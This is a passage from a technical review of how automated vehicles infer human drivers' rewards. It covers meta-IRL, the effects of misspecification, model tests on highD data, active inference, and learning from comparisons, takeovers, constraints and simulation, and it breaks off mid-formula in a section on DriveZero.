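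Wang, Li and Chan (2021), in *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks*, applied the idea to simulated lane changes. Their method has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop starts from shared parameters θ and trains on each task i separately, using adversarial IRL, which gives adapted parameters θᵢ. The outer loop then moves the shared parameters part of the way towards the average of the adapted ones:

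θ ← θ + β × average of (θᵢ − θ).

β sets the step size. For example, suppose a reward has only two weights, one on collisions and one on gap size. If conservative drivers have weights of −10 and 3 and neutral drivers have −10 and 1, the starting point settles near −10 and 2. An aggressive driver with weights of −10 and −1 then differs from the starting point only in the gap weight. Training from zero would also have to find the collision weight, and a few demonstrations without crashes contain little information about it.

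The researchers built a simulator with programmed experts that drive in three styles. They used 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral lane changes to learn the starting point, then adapted it using 5 to 50 aggressive ones. The model decided which gap to enter and when to start the lane change. About ten aggressive demonstrations were enough for the model to change lanes successfully in most test episodes.

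For comparison, they trained one model on the conservative and neutral styles together before adapting it, and another from scratch on only the aggressive demonstrations. The table shows how much the distribution of each quantity differed from the aggressive expert's, so lower values are better.

| Quantity | Meta-learning | Joint training, then adaptation | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
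| Maximum acceleration | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Maximum speed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Minimum acceleration | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Minimum speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The comparison with joint training is the most informative because both models had trained on the same 6,000 earlier demonstrations. It suggests that how the data are pooled matters, as well as how much data there is. The test was harder because the aggressive style lay outside the range of the two training styles.

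Still, two training tasks are very few for meta-learning, and programmed experts are more uniform than people. Adapting the model also took further practice in the simulator, beyond the ten demonstrations. Wang and colleagues evaluated the adapted driving policy but did not use the learned reward under new vehicle dynamics. Their version of adversarial IRL lacks the separate shaping term meant to make such a transfer possible.

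### Does pooling solve the rare-condition problem?

Pooling helps when an event is rare for each driver but common enough across all of them. In the earlier example of swerving onto the verge, 500 hours of one person's driving would contain only about four informative scenes. Pooling 500 hours from each of 111 drivers would provide the 400 scenes needed to estimate the average weight to within about 0.1. If individual weights vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated average can be used to predict a new driver's weight to within about 0.3 before that driver has faced the choice.

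The pool can also link drivers' behavior in one condition to their behavior in another. If it includes people who drove on both dry and snowy roads, it may show that those who keep long gaps on dry roads slow down most in snow. A few minutes of dry-road driving would then help predict how a new driver will behave in snow.

If nobody in the pool has driven on ice, neither benefit is available. A mixture can assign a driver to the cautious type, but the data contain no examples of how that type drives on ice. A network that predicts weights from the scene has to extrapolate, and a meta-learned starting point contains only what the earlier tasks had in common. That may include a strong penalty for collisions, which would help a planner that is given the road's grip, but it won't include a preference that appears only on ice.

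None of these driving studies tested a change in weather or road grip. Based on the lane-change experiment, a well-prepared model might need about ten demonstrations of a new condition instead of thousands. If informative scenes are as rare as one in 100,000, collecting ten would still take about 1,400 hours of ordinary driving.

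## What if drivers do not maximise a reward?

Standard IRL assumes that drivers know what is on the road and mostly choose what they like best, even when each driver is given a personal reward. A driver who overtakes a cyclist with half a metre to spare may not mind passing close, or may not have seen the cyclist. Standard IRL treats the close pass as a preference in both cases.

Suppose the time saved by passing close to a cyclist is worth 1 point, and a driver who sees the cyclist leaves room 95 per cent of the time. Under the maximum entropy formula, her penalty for passing close is then 3.9 points. If she overlooks one cyclist in five and passes close each time, the recordings contain 24 per cent close passes. Fitting a model that assumes she saw every cyclist gives a penalty of only 2.2 points, and more recordings make that wrong figure more precise. A self-driving car with this reward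 would pass close to a cyclist it had detected whenever the time saved was worth 3 points, although the driver would usually have left room when she saw the cyclist.

False beliefs cause the same kind of error. In the earlier example of a stationary queue on a wet road, a driver who thinks the road is dry brakes at 30 metres in 73 per cent of cases and crashes. If the researcher assumes she knew the road was wet, the fitted crash penalty is 0.7 points instead of 10. Limited planning can also look like a preference. A driver who thinks only two seconds ahead may stay behind a slow truck because pulling out takes effort now and the benefit comes after those two seconds. A researcher who assumes she plans further ahead will conclude that she doesn't mind driving slowly.

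In their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned that IRL can give wrong results if it relies on wrong assumptions about a person's information, long-term plans or available actions. A driver with worn brakes, for example, seems to dislike hard braking if the researcher assumes that the brakes work.

They illustrated the problem with a simulated person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes noisy but rational choices assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second model, which allows for people who give extra weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to her not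 caring.

Steinhardt and Evans also explain why accurate predictions are weak evidence that an inferred reward is correct. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. Long recordings of the same person would help reveal the goal, but cameras above a motorway record many drivers for a few seconds each.

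### Which wrong assumptions does IRL tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about behaviour are harmless. Let f be the rule by which the researcher thinks a reward produces behaviour, and g the rule that really produced it. With unlimited data, IRL finds a reward R′ that satisfies

f(R′) = g(R),

where R is the true reward. The error in f is harmless if R′ and R still agree. They used two standards of agreement: the rewards have the same best policies, or they rank all policies in the same order.

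They compared three models of behaviour. In the first, the driver always acts optimally. In the second, the driver is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value, assuming the best possible driving afterwards. In the third, the driver follows maximum causal entropy, the version of the maximum entropy model that allows for random outcomes.

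| Assumed behaviour | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions have the highest | A wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but without a simple description | A wrong degree of randomness |

The driver who overlooks one cyclist in five still leaves room for most cyclists, so the fitted reward correctly ranks leaving room above passing close. If she overlooked more than about 47 per cent of them, as she might at dusk, she would pass most of them closely and the fitted reward would reverse that ranking.

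None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. For the discount factor, potential-based shaping explains why. Suppose the researcher assumes a factor γ₁ but the driver's is γ₂. Adding γ₁Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward leaves the researcher's fit unchanged, whatever the potential Φ. Under the driver's real discount factor, however, the additions no longer cancel. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they come to

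−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …].

With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, a potential Φ of 1,000 for the left lane leaves a bonus of 10 points for every step spent there. The recordings do not limit the size of Φ, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can outweigh the true reward.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large such errors can be. Their measure removes differences between two rewards that never affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping with the correct discount factor, and scales both rewards to the same size. The distance between them is then 0 if they rank all policies identically, and at most 1 otherwise. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more, which corresponds to an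 angle of at least about 60 degrees between the two rewards. The result holds for all the standard models of behaviour, wherever actions affect what happens next.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as harmful. A driver with a very slight liking for large gaps might choose the larger of two gaps 50.5 per cent of the time, and a driver with an equally slight dislike of them 49.5 per cent. Their rewards are opposite, but an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. A strong preference in a common situation would still be recognisable despite the same error.

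These theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that the negative results may not hold if the researcher restricts the reward. For example, a weighted sum of speed, headway and jerk can't include a bonus of 10 points for the left lane, because lane isn't one of its features. But a short list of features doesn't prevent every error. The crash penalty of 0.7 points on the wet road was wrong even though it came from fitting a single weight.

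### A driver model on German motorways

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) tested a widely cited driver model on real traffic. Sadigh and colleagues designed the model so that a self-driving car could predict how a human driver would respond to its actions, but they had demonstrated it only in a simplified simulation. The model's reward is a weighted sum of four features: the squared difference from a preferred speed, closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road edge, and closeness to other cars.

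The researchers used the highD dataset of drone recordings from six locations on German motorways. On average, a recording covers 416 metres of road and shows each vehicle for about 14 seconds. From 57 recordings, they extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left. They excluded moves to the right because German drivers must return to the right lane when it is free, and the reward has no feature for that rule.

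They fitted separate reward weights to each lane change with Levine and Koltun's Laplace approximation. The fit failed for 2,302 lane changes. For each of the other 3,279, they placed a simulated driver with the fitted weights in the same scene where the human had changed lane, and gave it the surrounding cars' exact future paths.

| Outcome | Number | Share of successful fits | Share of all lane changes |
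| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 23.6% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 15.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| No fit | 2,302 | – | 41.2% |

The model therefore chose the right manoeuvre in 40 per cent of the cases it could fit, even though it was tested on its own training scenes. When it did change lane, it left smaller safety margins than people did. Its average inverse time to collision was 0.47 per second (equivalent to about 2 seconds), compared with 0.19 for humans (about 5 seconds). Its average time gap to the car ahead was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for humans. When the model stayed in lane, it tailgated, whereas human drivers drift back and forth around a preferred gap.

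Siebinga and colleagues blame much of this on the features. The collision feature surrounds each car with a penalty zone of fixed size, and people often enter that zone when they change lane. To match this behaviour, the fitted collision weight has to be low. The simulated driver then has little reason to avoid the car ahead, while moving into the left lane still carries a penalty, so it stays in its lane and hits that car. Fitting the weights to human driving can thus make a model with bad features more dangerous. The researchers suggest a feature based on time to collision and expect more data to help only slightly.

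The optimiser probably contributed too, because the simulated driver planned only five frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. In that time, a car braking at the simulation's limit of 6.6 m/s² gains only 13 centimetres of distance but slows by 1.3 m/s. The plan therefore includes the loss of speed but almost none of the benefit of braking. A plan this short also cannot explain a driver who enters a slow left lane to overtake a truck far ahead. Siebinga and colleagues chose the short horizon to follow the original model and keep the fitting manageable, and they did not test a longer one.

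The failed fits have a separate cause. In 97 per cent of them, the fitting procedure pushed strongly towards a reward for deviating from the preferred speed. The researchers took each driver's highest recorded speed as the preferred speed and assumed that drivers could set their speed directly. A driver who waits behind a truck and accelerates after pulling out would then appear to have avoided her preferred speed for most of the recording. This explanation is an inference, but it matches Steinhardt and Evans's warning about misjudging which actions a person can take.

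The test provides much less evidence about whether drivers are rational. Moving left early to pass a distant truck is sensible, and the model failed because its plan was too short to include the benefit. The fitting method allows for imperfect human choices, but the simulated driver always takes the action with the highest reward over its plan, which may add to the mismatch. Separating the causes would require one test that lengthens the plan without changing the features and another that changes only the features. Huang and colleagues used five-second plans and a risk feature that depends on headway, and got better results on American data, but they also changed the method and the measure of success.

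### Inferring what the driver overlooked

One remedy is to model the driver's mistakes explicitly. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver attends to a subset C of the objects on the road and plans as if the others did not exist. Attending to more objects usually improves the plan but takes mental effort. The probability of attending to C is proportional to

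exp[V(C) − |C| + λ · φ(C)].

V(C) is how well the resulting plan works on the real road, |C| is the number of objects in C, and φ(C) counts objects by type. The weights λ describe the driver's biases, so a negative weight for ice means she tends to ignore it. The program calculates the probability of the recorded driving under every possible C and averages the results, weighting each by how likely that C is. It then searches for the λ that makes the recordings most probable.

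In the cyclist example, if the researcher already knows that a driver who sees a cyclist passes close 5 per cent of the time, she can infer from 24 per cent close passes that the driver overlooked one cyclist in five.

Banerjee and colleagues compared this approach with IRL on a small grid with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars, where a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. They simulated 100 drives by someone who tends to ignore ice. For IRL, they supplied the true reward and fitted bonuses for driving on ice, the discount factor and the randomness of the choices. The bonuses reproduced the driver's failure to notice ice poorly. The best-fitting policy was more random than the simulated driver and sometimes missed the goal. The driver had used two ice patches between cones about equally often, while the IRL policy used the first and largely avoided the second.

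They estimated the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers on the same type of grid, using 125 drives each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that these drivers usually attended to parked cars whatever their bias, which made the bias hard to infer from their behaviour. The researchers then recovered three attention biases in ten traffic scenes from Waymo's public data, using 12 minutes of simulated driving for each of 215 drivers.

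All these drivers were simulated, and the researchers supplied the reward. Inferring rewards and biases together is much harder and remains future work. The 24 per cent of close passes fit a driver who overlooks one cyclist in five as well as they fit one who sees every cyclist but minds close passes less. Scenes in which the driver could hardly have missed the cyclist would help to tell the two apart. Skalse and Abate cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest joint explanation is not enough to learn both the reward and the model of behaviour from one set of data.

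### Acting on uncertain beliefs

In *active inference*, a theory from computational neuroscience, a driver uses an internal model of the road, which may be wrong, to predict what she will observe after each possible action. She prefers actions that reduce her uncertainty and lead to the observations she wants, such as steady progress and a safe gap.

*Expected free energy* combines these two aims in one number, and lower values are better. Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, define it for a belief b and an action a as

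EFE(b, a) = E[D(b′ ‖ P)] + E[H(o′)].

E is an average over what the driver expects to happen. The first term measures how far her next belief b′ would be from P, the distribution of situations she prefers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The second term, the entropy H of the next observation o′, measures how unclear that observation would be. This entropy is higher, for example, when she drives close behind a tall truck.

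Suppose a driver wants a comfortable gap with probability 0.95 and to be too close with probability 0.05. If she expects exactly these probabilities after braking, the first term is 0. If she expects each outcome with probability 0.5 after accelerating, the first term is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), which is 0.83. She adds up the expected free energy over her plan, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of minus that total. With a one-step plan and equally clear observations, she is therefore e^0.83 (about 2.3) times as likely to brake as to accelerate.

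This is close to the maximum entropy formula, with negative free energy in place of the reward. Active inference therefore still assumes that drivers pursue something they value. It adds that they act on beliefs about the road that may be wrong, and that they have a motive to gather information.

Wei and colleagues selected 1,254 recordings of car following, about five hours in total, from a 175-metre stretch of highway in China. They fitted the model to 70 per cent of the recordings and kept the rest for testing. The data couldn't separate preferences from beliefs, because a driver who wants a short gap behaves like one who wants a longer gap and believes the gap is about to widen. The researchers therefore added a term that favours accurate beliefs about traffic, an assumption about the driver that did not come from the recordings.

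The fitted model predicted acceleration better than the Intelligent Driver Model, and about as well as or better than two cloned neural networks. Its simulated positions were also more accurate than those of the Intelligent Driver Model and one of the networks. But in the lanes it was trained on, some of its 15 training runs produced far more rear-end collisions than others, while the Intelligent Driver Model had none.

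In the crash the researchers examined, the model's belief stopped responding as the car ahead came dangerously close. The training data contained no crashes, so the model had not learned to recognise such a situation. When the researchers replaced its learned beliefs about traffic with simple physics and kept its preferences, all the crashes disappeared, although more trajectories strayed far from the human ones. They could make this change because the model kept beliefs and preferences separate. However, the learned preference still peaked at a gap of 18 metres, and the model had no input for speed or grip that could change it.

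### Three ways to nearly crash

Schumann and colleagues used active inference to model what people do in the last seconds before a possible collision. Every 0.2 seconds, their simulated driver estimates the other car's motion from how large it looks and how fast its image grows, but it can't detect growth below a known human threshold. It then simulates 75 possible futures for the other car, giving more weight to those in which that car obeys traffic rules, until the car visibly breaks them.

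She doesn't make a new plan at every step. Instead, she builds up evidence E that the present plan is failing:

E(now) = E(before) + λ × surprise.

Surprise is the gap between the best outcomes the driver could wish for and those she expects under her plan. When the evidence, E, reaches 1, she makes a new six-second plan by comparing a limited number of options. In one simulation, the car ahead braked while both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to build up enough evidence and 0.2 to move her foot to the brake, or 1.4 seconds in all.

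The researchers adjusted thirteen parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two scenarios, then reused them in a third.

In the first scenario, the car ahead brakes hard. Across 896 simulations, the model responded sooner when the gap was shorter and braked harder when the danger was more urgent, closely matching earlier human data. It collided only at the shortest gap, half a second, for which there were no human data. It also tended to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones. Previous studies suggest the same pattern in human drivers but are not detailed enough to test it properly.

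In the second scenario, an oncoming car enters the driver's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. The human data came from 21 or 22 people per angle in a British driving simulator. Most people avoided the steep incursion by steering towards the opposite lane and the shallow one by steering towards the shoulder, but most collided at the medium angle. The model reproduced this pattern and collided in 82 per cent of the medium cases. Its simulated driver hesitates because she doesn't know where the car will go and expects it to return to its lane. An IRL model that assumed the people in the simulator knew where the car was going could explain their crashes only by a weak dislike of crashing.

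The third scenario used data from a Canadian simulator. A car on a side road turned right into the driver's path, either from a standstill or without stopping. For each variant, the researchers compared 96 simulations of the model with the first responses of 26 people. Like the people, the model avoided most collisions with the car that started from a standstill and often hit the one that didn't stop. Its median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the people's.

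The model also differed from people in some ways. People steered sooner in the shallow incursion than in the steep one, but the model did not reproduce this trend and typically steered at least half a second late in the shallow case. Its response times varied less than people's, probably because every simulated driver had the same parameters. It also hit the car that didn't stop slightly less often than people did. About a tenth of the people in that test crashed without any noticeable reaction, possibly because they were distracted, and the model does not simulate distraction.

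The researchers then removed or changed one part of the model at a time to see which parts mattered.

| Change to the model | Main effect |
| --- | --- |
| New plan at every step, without building up evidence | Responses far too fast |
| No uncertainty about the other car's future path | No collisions in the second and third scenarios, unlike people |
| No expectation that others obey the rules | Almost no collisions at the intersection |
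| Ten times as many options compared | Medium-incursion collisions fell from 82 to 52 per cent |
| No motive to reduce uncertainty | Little change, except in response times behind a braking car |

These results support the view that human collisions can come from uncertainty, trust in other drivers and limited planning. They provide little support for information-seeking, the most distinctive part of active inference. Schumann and colleagues expected this because their drivers could learn little more about the other car, and they report that information-seeking matters when the driver's view is blocked. They note that without information-seeking, the model resembles an ordinary planner that acts on uncertain beliefs.

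Its preferences also resemble an ordinary reward. The driver's preferred speeds follow a bell curve around her initial speed v₀, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The logarithm of that curve is −2(v − v₀)² plus a constant, a squared speed penalty like the one in Sadigh and colleagues' model. The other preferences multiply this curve, so their logarithms add like the terms of a weighted sum. The researchers set the penalties by hand at 1,000 points for driving on a lane boundary or in the opposite lane, 10,000 for a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s, and 15,000 for leaving the road.

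They also wrote the traffic rules by hand, separately for each scenario. The third test therefore reused the parameters but added the assumption that a turning car should give way. It is still a real test, because nobody adjusted the model to the Canadian responses. But recordings of about 65 incursions and 52 intersection conflicts were enough because people had already specified what drivers want, what they expect of others and how they perceive a threat. The close match doesn't show that real drivers have these preferences, since different preferences combined with different beliefs might fit equally well.

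The model also represents the real road separately from the driver's beliefs about it, so in principle it could describe someone who brakes on ice as if the road were dry. A researcher would have to specify both the actual grip and the grip the driver believes there is. None of the three scenarios involved a slippery road, and Schumann and colleagues list the effects of fog, heavy rain and snow on what drivers can see as future work.

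## What can supply the information ordinary driving lacks?

Recordings of ordinary driving can't show how much risk a driver would accept on ice to save time, or which of two rewards still holds on a wet road. Researchers can get this information by choosing the environments in which an expert drives, as Villin and colleagues do. They can also use people's judgements, takeovers of an automated car, inferred prohibitions, language models, or a hand-written reward combined with practice in simulation. Each method should be judged by what it adds to the recordings, the resources it takes, and what the researcher has to assume.

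### Comparing two trajectories

A person watches two clips and picks the better one. The usual model of the answer is the maximum entropy formula with only two candidates:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · [f(A) − f(B)])).

When a person is asked to choose between two trajectories, those two are the only options, so there is no partition function to approximate. Nobody has to drive either trajectory, and a simulator can supply clips that end in a crash.

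In the earlier example of a stationary queue on a wet road, one clip could show a car braking at 60 metres and stopping, and the other a car braking at 30 metres and hitting the queue. Ten independent choices of the early-braking clip would support the crash reward over the braking-point reward as strongly as ten real approaches on a wet road.

Comparisons save the most time when events are rare. Estimating the weight on swerving onto the verge took 400 scenes in which drivers were equally likely to brake or swerve, and finding that many required about 55,600 hours of recordings. At half a minute each, 400 comparisons take less than three and a half hours.

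Nearly everyone prefers a safe clip to a crash, so comparing the two shows only that the collision weight is strongly negative. To find its size, the researcher has to ask about risk. In the earlier example, pulling out on ice gains 0.8 points at a 5 per cent risk of collision, so a driver who would rather wait has a collision weight below −16. But a single clip can't convey a 5 per cent chance, and people are poor judges of small probabilities. The method also assumes that people judge clips by the same preferences they drive by, although someone watching a screen doesn't feel the braking and isn't under time pressure.

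### Comparisons labelled by rules

Rules can label far more comparisons than people can. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a network called DRiF to rank the risk of locations around the car. For every recorded moment, they sample 300 locations and compare pairs of them. Their rules rank a place where the car and another road user would be at the same time as riskiest. Next come places where their paths cross at different times, and then places that another road user will occupy. If both locations are in the same class, a rule-based score decides. The network pays a penalty of

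max(0, m − y(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are its risk values, m is a margin, and y is +1 if the rules rate the first location riskier and −1 if they rate the second riskier. The penalty disappears once the order is right by the margin m, so the network never has to reproduce the rules' absolute scores.

The same network also learns to plan from expert driving in the CARLA simulator. The table compares it with TF++, the strongest existing system in the test, on 220 simulated routes. Each system received either one or four camera frames at a time.

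| System | Successful routes | Routes with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TF++, one frame | 69.1% | 20.5% |
| DRiF, one frame | 67.3% | 25.5% |
| TF++, four frames | 69.1% | 22.7% |
| DRiF, four frames | 75.9% | 15.9% |

With four frames, DRiF had a collision on 35 routes and TF++ on 50. With one frame, DRiF did worse than TF++, so the benefit is not yet general. When the researchers trained the four-frame version on absolute risk scores instead of rankings, its success rate fell to 70.5 per cent, a difference of 12 routes. That result is encouraging for relative labels, but the labels contain only what the rules already express. They also compare places, whereas a driving reward has to compare whole trajectories. Tian and colleagues describe their rules as a simplified set for a quick test in simulation.

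Simple rules can also get the order wrong. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) tested several on pairs of scenes, one with a collision and one without. The best rule, a version of time to collision, assigned higher risk to the collision scene in about 68.5 per cent of pairs. A combination of rules and learning raised this to 79.3 per cent. The rules tested were not Tian and colleagues', but the result suggests that automatic labels can contain many errors.

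Physics can help label which of two scenes is riskier. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) takes a recorded scene, changes one physical variable in a direction that increases collision risk, and labels the altered scene as riskier. Reducing grip in this way could teach a model that the same gap is more dangerous on ice, without any recordings of ice, but not how much larger the gap should be.

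### Learning from takeovers

A person who supervises an automated car provides information both when she takes over and when she doesn't. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, turn this into constraints on Q(s,a), the long-run cost of action a in state s. If B is a fixed threshold, then:

- Q(s,a) ≤ B for driving that the supervisor leaves alone;
- Q(s,a) > B for the driving just before she takes over;
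- Q(s,a) < Q(s,a′) for each action a she takes after that and every alternative a′.

The program penalises violations of these constraints and refits Q after each drive. In a real and simulated driving task, it learned from scratch to avoid collisions using a few hundred samples of expert control, which took about one minute to collect. The supervisor spent longer than that watching, which also produced training data. The method needs so little expert control because the supervisor intervenes when the program goes wrong, in situations that recordings of skilled drivers seldom include.

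Spencer and colleagues assume that the supervisor takes over as soon as the driving stops being good enough, and only then. Drivers of ordinary cars often take over for other reasons. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which most takeovers were voluntary. Drivers were adjusting the system to their wishes in situations unrelated to traffic. These takeovers are useful evidence of preferences, but a learner that treats them as warnings of danger will draw the wrong conclusion.

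Q also combines the reward with the dynamics. If a supervisor on a dry road always takes over at the 30-metre mark, the program learns to assign a low value to passing the mark without braking. This doesn't help on a wet road, where braking at the mark is too late.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, infer a reward from takeovers instead. They assume that the existing policy already maximises some unknown reward r, up to the usual randomness, and that the human's reward is

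r + w_R · f_R,

where f_R contains only the features on which the two disagree. The gradient for w_R is the human's features during takeovers minus those the current policy produces in simulation. The program doesn't need to know r, because the existing policy's action probabilities contain enough information about it. If a car drives well except that it follows too closely, one weight has to be learned instead of seven. By the d/(2n) rule, that takes about a seventh of the independent demonstrations for the same prediction accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that their method needed fewer interventions than the alternatives in simulated and real tasks. The saving depends on knowing which features are in dispute.

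Takeovers become rarer as a system improves, so *TakeAD* (2025) creates them in simulation. It selects types of scenario in which the driving model scores badly, and a rule hands control to an expert program for two seconds. This can provide many dangerous cases, but the preference data come from the program rather than from human drivers. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses real takeovers and allows that the human may also drive imperfectly. It trains a model to score alternative trajectories, so the car doesn't have to copy whatever the driver did after a hurried takeover.

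### Inferring what is forbidden

Constraint inference looks for prohibitions in ordinary recordings. It treats some of the things that drivers never do as impossible choices, whatever reward they would bring:

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z_allowed if ζ is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

Here Z_allowed sums only over allowed trajectories. If the model without the ban gives the forbidden trajectories a total probability of q, banning them multiplies the probability of every other trajectory by 1/(1 − q). In 2020, Scobee and Sastry proposed starting from a known reward and repeatedly adding the ban that removes the most probability without excluding any recorded trajectory. The process stops when another ban would improve the fit too little.

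The probability q that the model assigns to an action in each scene helps distinguish a forbidden action from an unneeded one. If drivers had a good reason to use the hard shoulder and never did, a ban is plausible, but on an empty road they had no reason to use it. The table shows how strong the evidence for a ban is, given q, when nobody takes the action.

| Expected without a ban (q) | Chance that nobody does it in 35 scenes | Scenes needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
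| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 70% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

The value of q depends on the reward, which researchers usually have to estimate from the same recordings. If they overestimate how much a driver cares about speed, they will mistake her patience for obedience to a rule.

In 2022, Liu, Luo and colleagues published a benchmark that includes highway scenes based on the highD recordings. In these scenes, methods have to recover a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars. The experimenters specify these limits, so they can check the answers, but the test does not measure how well a method would find the limits that real drivers set themselves.

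A ban on collisions removes the need to choose a collision weight, for which ordinary recordings set no lower limit. On ice, however, every available trajectory may carry some risk of a crash. An absolute ban would then rule them all out, so someone still has to decide what probability of a crash is acceptable.

A mistaken ban can be worse than a wrong weight. If no recorded driver used the verge and the program forbids it, the car can't swerve there when an oncoming car crosses the centre line. More data from the same roads may not correct the mistake. In the queue example, dry-road recordings support a ban on passing the 30-metre mark without braking just as strongly as a ban on hitting the queue.

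### Asking a language model

Text contains explanations of driving behaviour that recordings of positions and speeds lack. For example, people brake earlier in the rain because stopping takes longer. A language model could use such knowledge to suggest features, write a reward function or judge which explanation of a manoeuvre is more plausible. Each query costs much less than recording more driving.

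The answer can serve as a prior, a set of initial beliefs about the weights. In the queue example, the dry-road recordings show only that the weights on crashing and on passing the 30-metre mark add up to −10. Suppose a language model suggests −15 for crashing, give or take 5, and 0 for the mark, give or take 1. If the two estimates are independent and the ranges are standard deviations, Bayes' rule gives weights of about −10.2 for crashing and 0.2 for the mark. A planner with this reward brakes early on the wet road.

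If the language model had swapped the two suggestions, the result would be about 0.2 and −10.2. The planner would brake too late, and the mistake would not show in the fit to the dry-road recordings. Text about driving also tends to describe how people should drive, so a driver who reads that two seconds is a safe headway may still keep a headway of one second.

Published measurements of this approach are scarce. Researchers have not yet shown that language-model suggestions make a reward inferred from human driving more accurate in new road conditions. A useful test would fit rewards to dry-road recordings with and without the suggestions, then compare how accurately they predict the same drivers' behavior on wet roads.

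### Writing the reward and practising in simulation

Engineers already know that crashes are bad and can write this into a reward. Reinforcement learning then lets a simulated car crash, recover and try again. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that this practice can take a lot of experience and needs a realistic simulator.

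Waymo combined practice with imitation in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). The policy learned to assign high probability to human drivers' actions and to earn a reward for staying away from other objects and the road edge. The researchers drew on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained on the tenth of ten-second scenes that a separate model rated most likely to produce a collision or near miss. The table shows how often each method collided or left the road, and how far it travelled relative to the human driver.

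| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance relative to human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Waymo reports a reduction of over 38 per cent in the hardest scenes, where the failure rate fell from 4.21 to 2.59 per cent. Across all scenes, the combined method failed slightly more often than adversarial imitation and covered less distance. The hand-written reward therefore helped most where good demonstrations were scarce.

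The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of adversarial imitation. Seven of the combined method's failures involved entering the wrong lane or merging badly, while none of the adversarial imitation failures did. The combined method's reward had no term for lanes. Another 15 of its failures happened because the car had departed from the human's path and a recorded car, unable to react, drove into it.

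*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on practice in simulation. Copies of one policy drive all the simulated road users for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The policy gets +1 for reaching its goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A penalty also keeps it close to a behavioural clone trained on a small amount of human driving. The researchers then put the trained policy among recorded human traffic and counted the collisions it caused.

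| Human driving used | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% |

An imitation method trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes. Practice seems to have taught the policy to avoid collisions, and half an hour of human driving was enough to teach it most of the conventions it needed. However, the policy left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes with 30 minutes of human data, up from 0.6 per cent without any.

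### DriveZero

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, uses no human trajectories as supervision. Its developers first trained a policy called DriveRL in simulated worlds based on recordings from nuPlan, a public driving benchmark. They ran up to 196,608 worlds in parallel for about 21 hours, which amounts to roughly 330 years of driving at five steps a second.

Their hand-written reward deducts 1 point for a collision and about 2 for leaving the road, and adds 0.5 for reaching a goal. At each step, it also adds

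(1/110) × q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆,

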